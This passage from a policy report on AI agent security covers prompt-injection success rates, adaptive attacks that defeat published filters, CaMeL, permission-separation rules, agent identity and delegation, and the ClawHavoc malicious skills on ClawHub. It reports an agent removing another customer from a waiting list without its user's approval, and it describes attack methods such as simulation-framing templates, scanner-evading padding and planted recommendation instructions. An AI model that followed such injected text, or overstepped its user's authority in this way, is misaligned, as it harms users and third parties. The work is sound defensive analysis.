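The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

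Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. That seems too reassuring, because a specialist would presumably do better than the average, which includes many clumsy attempts. The researchers also note that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

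Newer models appear to be harder to fool. Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's June 2026 card that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic adds that Claude Mythos 5, a model of the same class, achieved the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injections but only 97.13% robust to indirect ones.

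These numbers do not form a single downward trend, because each test used its own scenarios, attackers and definition of success. Independent attackers also keep succeeding. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, records successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent, in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. It reports that an outside researcher's targeted attack later worked about 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

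### What a low success rate is worth

A success rate of 1% sounds like a strong defence. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 and the attempts are independent, a single attempt fails with probability 0.99 and a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore gets through at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

At a 1% success rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. If the developer cuts the rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after a hundred attempts and 63% after a thousand. The number of attempts an attacker needs therefore grows in proportion to the reduction in the rate, and sending an email costs almost nothing. An attacker can also spread the attempts across many victims. If ten thousand agents read the same web page with hidden instructions,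 a 1% rate means about a hundred successes.

Real attempts are not independent, so repeated attacks can succeed either less or more often than independence would imply. If a text fails because the model has learned to resist that kind of trick, sending it another ninety-nine times may achieve little. But attackers learn from failure. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, even the most resistant.

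The average can also hide large differences between tasks. In about 12,000 attempts, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so its 0.5% attack success rate combines 24 scenarios in which nobody succeeded with 13 in which the rate was higher. An operator who uses the agent in a way that resembles one of those 13 has less protection than the average implies.

A low success rate for attacks helps operators somewhat, because an attacker who has to try many times is easier to notice. David C recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs and watching for failed tool calls, which may show that someone is refining an attack. But this works only if the attacker practises on the victim's system, and anyone can subscribe to the same model, build a similar inbox agent and practise in private.

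### Filters and training

One approach is to make injections succeed less often. Developers train models to resist them, and operators add filters that screen incoming text or mark it as data. Many of these defences have looked excellent in their inventors' own tests.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. They objected that inventors usually test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, so they used adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence. In one method, a program writes a text, tries it on the defended system, scores how close it came to succeeding, and repeats the process, using the scores to write better versions. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

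Most of the twelve defences had originally reported success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks got above 90% against most of them. The results for some of the defences against injection were as follows:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
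| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the old attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. On a selected set of scenarios, human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

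These percentages come from a search that can try many texts before it finds one that works, whereas the competition's 0.5% to 8.5% counted every failed attempt. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power and, for the detectors, told them how confident the detector was each time. A criminal may have neither advantage. The results therefore suggest that a patient attacker with good feedback could probably get past these filters, not that nine in ten hostile emails would.

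Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still worth having against careless attackers. Filters reduce usefulness mainly through false alarms. Many successful injections look like ordinary office messages about company policy, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also stop genuine messages. If the company received 10,000 emails a day and the filter wrongly held 1%, someone would have to release 100 messages a day. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. David C warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

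### CaMeL

The other family of remedies accepts that some injections will succeed and limits what they can do. CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025. It builds on an earlier idea of Willison's, which was to let one model plan and act while another reads untrusted material. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, sets out its parts. Suppose an employee tells the inbox agent to send Ms Jones her latest invoice, at the address she gives in her most recent email. The system would handle the request like this:

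1. A planning model receives the employee's request but not the email. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python: fetch the email, extract the address, fetch the invoice, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes all the tool calls.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and extracts the address. It returns the address to the interpreter and cannot pass instructions to the planning model, so hidden text in the email cannot add a step to the plan.
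4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address came from an outside email, for example, and only Ms Jones and the accounts department may read the invoice.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the call and the labels and either allows or denies it.

The labels guard against an attacker who changes the data but leaves the plan alone. If hidden text in the email makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, every step of the plan is still correct, but the invoice would go to the wrong person. The policy blocks the call because the attacker is not among the invoice's permitted readers, so nobody has to recognise the hidden text as an attack. CaMeL resembles a parameterised query in that it has a fixed plan with a slot for untrusted data, but the separation is in the software around the model.

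An injection can still corrupt a value that the policy lets through, such as the quantity in an order, or distort a summary that a person will read. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also points out that Python decides many things only when a program runs, which makes it hard to analyse a plan beforehand and prove where its data will go.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. The planning model has to write its plan before anyone has read the email. This works for an employee's specific request but not for an instruction to deal with whatever comes in. The company could prepare fixed plans for order enquiries, returns and changes of address and pass everything else to a person, but the agent would then be closer to conventional software. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and a strict policy will sometimes block a legitimate request, for instance when Ms Jones wants a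 copy sent to her accountant. However, operators can add such a layer without retraining the model, which most of them could not do anyway.

### Keeping three kinds of access apart

A simpler design rule depends only on what an agent can access. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to fetch the private data and send it out. Willison cites a tool that connects agents to the code-hosting site GitHub. It let an agent read comments that anyone could write, open private code and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

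Stolen data can leave through routes that are easy to overlook. Loading an image from a web address can send data to whoever owns the address, and so can a link that the user clicks. When researchers reported such attacks on commercial products, the makers usually closed the route. Users who combine tools from different suppliers have no single maker to do this for them. Willison notes that designs like CaMeL don't help these users either, because they are meant for application developers. He advises these users to entirely avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

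Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, a person must supervise the agent, or its actions must be checked in some other reliable way. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything out. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections.

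Meta illustrates the choices with an assistant called Email-Bot. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or require a person to approve any draft to an untrusted recipient. An agent can also change its configuration partway through a task. It might search the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

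The inbox agent has all three properties because it reads strangers' messages, can look up orders, and sends replies and refunds. Under Meta's rule, a person would have to approve its replies, which would defeat much of its purpose. David C describes an alternative from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. While handling an email from Ms Jones, the agent could look up only her orders. A hidden instruction to forward other customers' orders would fail because the harness would refuse the lookup, and ordinary enquiries would need no approval. The company would still have to verify that the message came from Ms Jones. Customers cannot grant themselves refunds, so refund requests would go to a person.

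Meta acknowledges that its rule works poorly for some uses, such as background processes where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. People may also approve a warning without reading it. The rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, and Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

### What an assessor could check

A regulator could require a maximum attack success rate, but it would first have to decide what to measure. VentureBeat found that developers reported results for an earlier generation of models in different ways. Anthropic published attack success rates for four types of agent. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but didn't separate types of agent or show the effect of repeated attempts. Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant to attacks but gave no absolute rates. A usable requirement would have to specify the task, the harness,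 the number of attempts, the attackers' skill and knowledge, and the date of the test.

Even then, a pass would mean only that these attackers failed. Nasr and colleagues point out that tests of this kind can show that a defence is broken but cannot prove that it is robust. A rule could more sensibly require operators to have skilled outsiders attack their agents regularly and to disclose the results at one, ten and a hundred attempts. Gray Swan already repeats its competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, and a three-week public contest with prizes for breaking agents in the harnesses that companies use.

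Design rules are easier to check. An assessor can list an agent's tools and data sources and see whether it combines all three kinds of access. With CaMeL, the assessor can give the interpreter a forbidden recipient and confirm that it blocks the call, without predicting what the model will do. The hard part is defining the terms. A regular supplier might count as a trusted sender, but somebody could take over the supplier's email account. Meta's limit applies to a session, but an agent with long-term memory can store a stranger's text in one session and read it in another. Descriptions of outside tools are also text that somebody else wrote.

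The existing baseline covers part of this. David C links the NCSC's advice to the European standard on security for AI systems, so official guidance on prompt injection already exists. Least privilege reduces the damage an injection can do, but operators usually apply it by checking whether the task requires each permission. The inbox agent would pass, because it needs the mailbox, the order database and the ability to reply. The danger comes from holding all of them while reading a stranger's message, so an operator could follow the usual rule and still lose its customers' data to a single email. One more sentence in the existing access rules would probably close that gap, by requiring operators to assess permissions in combination and to restrict them whenever the agent reads text from outside.

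## Agent identity, delegation and permissions

To restrict an agent while it handles a stranger's email, the company's other systems need to know which agent is calling them and for whom it is working. When the inbox agent asks the order database for Ms Jones's latest order, there are four separate matters to settle:

- **Identification** means establishing which agent is calling, for example the inbox agent and not the one that pays invoices.
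- **Authentication** means checking proof that the caller really is that agent, such as a digital signature that only it can produce.
- **Authorisation** means deciding what the agent may do. The inbox agent may read orders but may not change prices.
- **Delegation** means passing part of a person's or agent's authority to an agent that acts on their behalf. The inbox agent might be using Ms Jones's authority, an employee's or the company's own.

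Proof of identity does not give an agent permission to act, though the two are easily confused. OpenAI warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. Security teams therefore also have to verify whom the agent is acting for.

### Employee accounts and service accounts

Companies have long had one kind of account for people and another for programs. If an employee lets an agent use her account to move a meeting, the agent can reach everything she can, including her payslips and ten years of email. The logs will show that she moved the meeting herself. If the login requires a code from her phone, she has to either approve logins all day or leave a session open for the agent.

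Many consumers already share their accounts in this way. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that use a browser where the user is already logged in, or login cookies that the user hands over. The website may then be unable to tell the agent from the user.

A service account, the kind a nightly backup program uses, separates the agent from any person. But administrators set its permissions in advance for one repetitive job, and its key may stay the same for years. An agent that chooses its actions based on incoming email would need every permission that any email might require. A service account also doesn't normally record whom the program is working for, because jobs like backups aren't done for a particular person.

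Mastrogiacomo argues in *AI Agents Are Eroding the Foundations of Cybersecurity* (2025) that agents are a third category of identity because they break three assumptions behind security systems: that identities are stable, access is intentional and behaviour follows patterns. He is an executive at an identity-security company, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Even if agents do need their own category of account, he concedes that most organisations could govern them by repurposing the identity platforms, logs and approval systems they already have. Each agent would need an entry with its permissions and a named human owner responsible for its actions, updates and retirement.

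### The confused deputy

The oldest account of what goes wrong when a program acts for somebody else is *The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the programmer Norm Hardy. It describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, on a commercial system with many users. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging information, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

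The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy's preferred remedy was a capability, a token that names a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file to make it write there, and the user had no such capability. CaMeL, the design that labels data with its permitted readers, is also named after capabilities.

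Guidance from six agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, describes a similar failure. To reduce friction, a company gives its procurement agent broad access, which it checks only once, and other agents gradually come to trust whatever the procurement agent does. An attacker who controls a minor tool then uses carefully crafted requests to get the agent to approve payments that an ordinary user could not. Because the payments go out under the agent's trusted name, they trigger no alert and the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

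Better authentication would not have stopped this attack, because the procurement agent really was the caller and had permission to approve payments. Nothing in the payment request showed that it had originated with an outsider. Restricting the agent's access would have limited the damage, but the agent needs some power to approve purchases to do its job, so the payment system also has to check where each request came from.

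### What the agencies recommend

The agencies want every agent to be a "distinct principal", with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. In a typical arrangement, the agent signs a fresh message with a private key each time it calls a service, and the service verifies the signature with the matching public key. The private key is never sent, so an eavesdropper cannot steal it. The key is safer in the harness, where the model cannot see it, because an attacker may be able to get the model to repeat anything it has read. If several agents share one key, someone who steals it can pose as any of them, and investigators can't tell which agent acted.

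A trusted registry lists each agent and the roles it may perform. Systems refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry, and administrators periodically compare the list with the agents actually running. This should catch pilot projects that were never switched off. The approach is harder to apply to sub-agents that exist for only a few minutes. Mastrogiacomo also points out that agents embedded in suppliers' products can work on a company's data without appearing in its inventory.

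Another of the agencies' scenarios shows why they want systems to check permissions at each request, not only at start-up. An attacker compromises an outside scheduling component that a customer support agent uses. Because the agent still relies on stored permissions, the attacker reaches sensitive account functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check would help only if it took account of what had changed since start-up.

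For privileged actions, the agencies recommend giving an agent credentials only when it needs them, and they want agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This proof helps against an attacker who has replaced the software, but not against prompt injection, which changes the text the model reads without changing the code.

Finally, the agencies would forbid agents to change their own privileges, and they want delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. The ban has to cover indirect routes too, because an agent that cannot edit its permissions might still find an administrator's password in a shared document or ask an agent with more access to do the job for it.

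Much of the second problem would go away if authority could only shrink as it passed from one party to the next. Write P(x) for the set of actions that x permits or is allowed to take. An agent working for a user on a particular task could then take only the actions in

P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task),

which are the actions that all three sets have in common. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it should see only those of the person asking. Under the intersection rule, the bot could hold wide access and still answer each employee only from meetings that the employee may see. The patching agent that deleted firewall logs would have refused as well, since the insider who asked was outside the privileged IT group.

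The rule is harder to apply to the inbox agent, which acts for two parties, as Hardy's compiler did. The harness has to use Ms Jones's authority to look up her orders, and the company's authority, with a spending limit, to issue a refund. Somebody has to write down which authority applies to which tool.

Most of these measures extend existing rules on credentials and least privilege. Checking the authority of whoever started the request is less familiar for service accounts, but it most directly addresses the confused deputy problem. The agencies give no figures for how much harm these measures prevent, so the case for them rests on reasoning about how attacks work.

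### How much exposure short-lived access removes

A simple calculation shows why temporary credentials appeal to security teams. Suppose an agent has standing access to five systems for 30 days. Its exposure is

5 systems × 30 days × 24 hours = 3,600 system-hours.

Now suppose that the agent performs 40 tasks in the same month, and that each task opens one system for 15 minutes:

40 tasks × 1 system × 0.25 hours = 10 system-hours.

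The second arrangement reduces exposure by a factor of 360. Exposure is a good measure of the danger from stolen credentials. A thief who copies a standing key on the first day can use it for the rest of the month, but a 15-minute credential copied at a random moment remains valid for only seven and a half minutes on average.

The measure is much worse for prompt injection because the hidden instruction arrives with the task, when the credential is valid. If all 40 tasks involve reading a stranger's email, an attacker has 40 opportunities under either arrangement. The temporary credentials still help because each hijacked task can reach one system instead of five, but that reduces what the attacker can reach by a factor of five, not 360.

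System-hours also count an hour in the payment system the same as an hour in the list of parking spaces. They leave out how much of each system the agent can reach and how fast it works. An agent that issues one £50 refund per second could pay out £45,000 in 15 minutes, so a time limit also needs a limit on the number or total value of actions. The effects can outlast the credential, for instance if the agent creates a new account. The service that issues temporary credentials is always running, which makes it an attractive target.

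A company could use system-hours to track whether it is reducing unnecessary access. If the law set a limit on system-hours, an operator could easily meet it without making anybody safer, by cutting idle access to harmless systems and leaving access to dangerous ones unchanged.

### Existing identity standards

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST issued their draft concept paper in February and took comments until 2 April. The standards they are considering divide the work as follows:

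| Standard | What it does | What it could do for agents |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues tokens that let a program use a service within set limits | Authorise an agent without giving it the user's password |
| OpenID Connect | Expresses who logged in and what they consented to | Connect an agent's request to a person |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Issue cryptographic identities to running programs | Identify and authenticate each agent |
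| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Set up an agent's accounts and retire them |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decides access from attributes of users and resources | Change an agent's permissions when circumstances change |

The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, already uses OAuth. A company could therefore build on existing standards, though Booth and colleagues also ask how those standards might need to change.

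Some of their questions are hard, such as how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, and what should happen when an agent combines information from several sources. For example, an employee might be allowed to see both the executives' travel plans and the list of companies that the legal department is researching. An agent that combined the two could reveal a secret takeover, even though the employee was permitted to make each lookup. The intersection rule would not prevent this, because it applies to one action at a time.

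NIST plans to turn the work into a practice guide, with examples its laboratories build from commercial products. The initial project covers agents inside enterprises, where the organisation has more control over the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources.

The standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, already partly support delegation chains. One of them, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), lets a program swap one token for another that names both a person and the program acting for them. Suppose an employee asks a coordinating agent to pay a bill, and the coordinating agent passes the job to an invoice agent. The new token can name the employee as the person being acted for, the invoice agent as the current actor and the coordinating agent as an earlier actor.

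However, the standard requires services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The record would help an investigator work out what happened, but a service that followed the standard would not refuse a request merely because it had passed through a compromised agent. A rule that only required "recorded chains of delegation" could therefore prevent very little harm. It would also need to forbid permissions from growing along the chain and require that services be able to cut off everything a compromised agent has delegated.

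The difficulties increase when a delegation chain crosses between organisations. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, concluded in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that current standards can handle simple cases within one organisation, but that problems remain with agents that work across several organisations or delegate repeatedly. A company can make its own agents use its registry, but it needs a contract to require the same of a supplier's agents.

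### Why the limits belong outside the model

Limits written into the model's instructions, such as a rule that the inbox agent must never refund more than £50, are unreliable. Drawing on experience of building a personal assistant, Lambert (2026) explains in *Ensuring proper AI security controls* that "the control and the actor live in the same location". The model weighs the instruction against everything it learned in training, and the instruction may disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation to make room.

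The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* describes the harness as affecting security, governance and operational risk. According to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, the agency urges organisations to use harness controls. Hidden instructions will sometimes succeed, so limits on an agent have to hold even after the model has followed them. For example, a £50 refund limit in the harness would still apply.

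The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, similarly advises companies that deploy agents to use established, deterministic controls. These include least privilege and sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment).

An agent that can write files may be able to edit the harness's settings, so it is safer to also enforce the most important limits in the system that receives the request. If the payment system has its own payment limit for the inbox agent's account, an attacker who takes over both the model and the harness will still be bound by it.

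An approval that names only the model can also go out of date when the operator changes the harness. In a July update on cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported benchmark results showing that a well-engineered harness can matter as much to capability as the model does. A harness that coordinates mid-tier models can perform comparably to the best models. The agency was discussing the search for software vulnerabilities, but the point probably applies more widely. An operator should therefore review an agent's permissions after a major change to either the model or the harness.

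### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

The main practical objection to narrow permissions is that people use agents for tasks they can't spell out. An employee who asks an agent to find out why the website is slow doesn't know whether the answer is in the server logs, the database or last week's code changes. The agent will fail if it has too little access, but giving it access to everything recreates the problem with the procurement agent.

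A company can respond by issuing permissions as the task proceeds. The agent might start with read access to the server logs and request access to the database if the logs show that it needs it. An ordinary program could grant routine requests automatically and pass unusual ones to a person. This preserves some flexibility, but it slows the work, and somebody has to write the policy that defines which requests are routine. If the agent gets stuck ten times a day, staff will be tempted to restore the broad access. The company with the procurement agent originally granted broad access "to reduce friction", so a rule that ignored the delays and extra work that narrow permissions create would probably fail in practice.

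Separating reading from acting helps with some open-ended work. The agencies suggest distinct roles, such as a "Reader" that gathers information and an "Actuator" that makes changes. The agent investigating the slow website could have wide read access but no permission to change anything, and a second agent could apply the one change the employee accepts. But wide read access is dangerous if the agent also reads text written by strangers and can send data out.

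OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, proposes a related principle called least agency in its 2026 list for agentic applications. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, while least agency limits how much it may decide and do on its own. For example, the inbox agent might keep its permission to issue refunds but be allowed to use it only after a fixed procedure has confirmed that the parcel is lost, which leaves the agent fewer decisions to make.

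Least agency is harder to check than least privilege. An assessor can compare an agent's permissions with the ones it has used over three months and ask about those it hasn't used, but there is no comparable list of decisions. A workable rule might require the operator to list the actions an agent may take without confirmation and justify each one. For an agent that needs wide powers, such as one that contains network attacks at night, neither principle removes much risk, and the operator has to rely more on isolation and the ability to undo changes.

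### Users' own agents and other people's websites

In the cases discussed so far, one company controls both the agent and the systems it calls. A shopper who sends her own agent to a store's website controls the agent but not the site. The store may have good reasons to restrict automated visitors, but it may also want to keep out an agent that compares the store's prices with a competitor's.

Pattison and colleagues, one of whom works at the AI company Imbue, argue for a strong presumption that people may use agents wherever they are entitled to go themselves. In their view, an agent only exercises its user's existing right of access, so it is more like a browser than a second visitor. They accept restrictions that address concrete risks such as fraud, server load or harm to other people's privacy, if no milder measure would work. They reject restrictions meant to lock in customers' data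 or protect a store's competitive position.

They also consider the obvious reply that a website may forbid a subscriber to share her login with a friend. They answer that the friend might otherwise have paid for a subscription, whereas the agent gains nothing for itself and would never have been a customer. This is less convincing than the comparison with a browser, because the firm that supplies the agent may still earn fees from the service and learn what the user buys. Agents can also cost websites more to serve. Pattison and colleagues report hearing from platforms that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user for a single query.

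The dispute has reached the American courts, where Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity under a law against computer hacking. Pattison and colleagues saw a standard forming in that case under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. But on 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the injunction. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking law. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that, in the court's view, the user accesses the site through the agent.

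The judges also thought a ban would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

The court's decision on a preliminary injunction depended on Amazon's likely prospects under one kind of law. Rijo reads a good deal into it in concluding that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar the agent traffic they now face. Websites can still try to block agents technically, and many prohibit them in their terms of service. Pattison and colleagues cite an earlier case, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, to support a platform's right to block automated access that its terms forbid.

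The court's view of the agent as the user's instrument is compatible with the security agencies' demand that every agent have its own identity, if the agent's credential names both the user and the agent. Legally, the shopper is the one visiting the store, but the store can still see that she is using an agent, apply a suitable traffic limit and block that agent if it misbehaves. Even a broad right of access would not cover everything an agent might do. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an August case in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. If the user had no right to remove other customers, she could not have delegated that right to the agent.

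Identity requirements also create a privacy problem. If every agent must name the person behind it, a website that people can now read anonymously could record who sent an agent, when and for what. Pattison and colleagues suggest that in such cases an agent should be able to show that somebody has authorised it without revealing who. A trusted issuer could sign a statement that the agent acts for a real account holder, and the website would verify the signature without learning the name. This protects the user only if the agent presents a different identifier to each website, because otherwise the sites could match their records. But an agent that changes identifiers is harder to hold to account after it causes harm, so someone, perhaps the issuer, would need to be able to trace it in serious cases.

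Agents that identify themselves honestly are the easiest to block. Pattison and colleagues would therefore require websites to disclose which agents they restrict and why, in return for agents identifying themselves. Without some such exchange, developers have an incentive to disguise their agents as people using ordinary browsers, and websites lose the information they need to tell a customer's assistant from an attacker's. A duty on agents to identify themselves probably needs to come with a limit on when websites may turn them away, which is as much a matter of competition policy as of security.

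## Third-party tools and components

An agent with its own identity and narrow permissions can still do damage if one of its parts came from an attacker. If the company wants the inbox agent to track parcels, someone can connect it to a courier's tool server or download ready-made instructions. Whoever wrote that component then influences what the agent does, usually with the agent's own permissions.

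### How agents gain abilities from outside

Many agents connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released it in November 2024, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and TechInformed lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted it. An MCP server sends the harness a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The harness shows this list to the model and passes the model's tool requests to the server, which carries them out. The protocol's specification leaves consent and tool safety to the software at either end of the connection.

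A skill is a folder built around a text file called SKILL.md, which contains a short description and instructions. Some skills also include scripts. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents load skills in stages. An agent first sees only the descriptions. It reads a skill's full instructions when a task seems to match, and runs the scripts if it needs them. A skill normally runs on the user's own computer with the user's permissions, whereas an MCP server may run on somebody else's computer.

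Plug-ins add features to a particular product and may bundle skills, tool servers and settings. An agent can also pass work to another firm's agent, and the operator may have no way to inspect that agent's components.

### What differs from an ordinary software dependency

Programmers have long built software from packages that strangers publish, and attackers have long planted malicious ones. A skill differs from an ordinary package because its text directs the agent, whereas a package's documentation has no effect when the program runs. Many skills contain only text. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub for *Context Matters*. Only 12% to 16% contained a script, except on the marketplace ClawHub, where 44% did.

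A programmer usually chooses a package and tests the program before release, but an agent can load a skill during a task, in a combination nobody has tested.

A component's description also affects whether the agent picks it. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models requests, each with two tools to choose from. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised the share of trials in which the model picked it by about 43 percentage points. A checkable specification had about the same effect as a single superlative. When the descriptions were identical, the models picked the first tool listed far more often.

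Praise sometimes led a model to choose an unsuitable tool. When a tool's numeric limit was too small for the job, praise raised the smaller model's selection rate for it from 16% to 51%. But praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong language or region, and it hardly ever led them to choose one that required access to data the job didn't need. The requests in that last test stated that no personal data was needed. These results suggest a problem with quality more than security. However, a malicious tool that also does its advertised job has no visible shortcoming that would lead the model to reject it.

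### The malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, where it can execute commands, change files and use the network. According to VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, most users get their skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. In early 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious (Koi, 2026). Of these, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The researcher Oren Yomtov worked with an OpenClaw agent on the audit and validated every finding.

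The ClawHavoc skills contained instructions to install malware, rather than the malware itself. Their professional-looking documentation had a "Prerequisites" section listing another program that the skill supposedly needed. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, which virus scanners cannot see inside. Mac users got a link to a page with a command to paste into the terminal. That command downloaded a script, which downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can buy for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

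The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for or mistype. They presented 111 skills as cryptocurrency tools, and gave 29 skills names that imitated ClawHub's own software, such as "clawhubb". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this "squatting" and warn that attackers can do the same with agents. Of the six skills outside the campaign, two had a backdoor around line 180 of otherwise working code, and a supposed weather tool sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address.

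Koi gave ClawHub the full list of malicious skills for removal. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824, including fake security scanners. The amount of harm is unclear because Koi counted malicious skills, not victims, and it sells protection against such software.

OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill. ClawHub computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the skill's package and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If the package is new, a language model analyses all of it, including the instructions. ClawHub blocks skills that the scan classes as malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw admitted that a skill with harmful instructions in natural language "won't trigger a virus signature".

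Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that its screening had not blocked. Two used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. Another contained 22 megabytes of padding to evade scanners, many of which skip very large files. A fourth posed as a financial adviser. Each time someone used it, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list without editing the skill. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. In June, ClawHub announced a partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA to help screen skills.

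### How common malicious skills are

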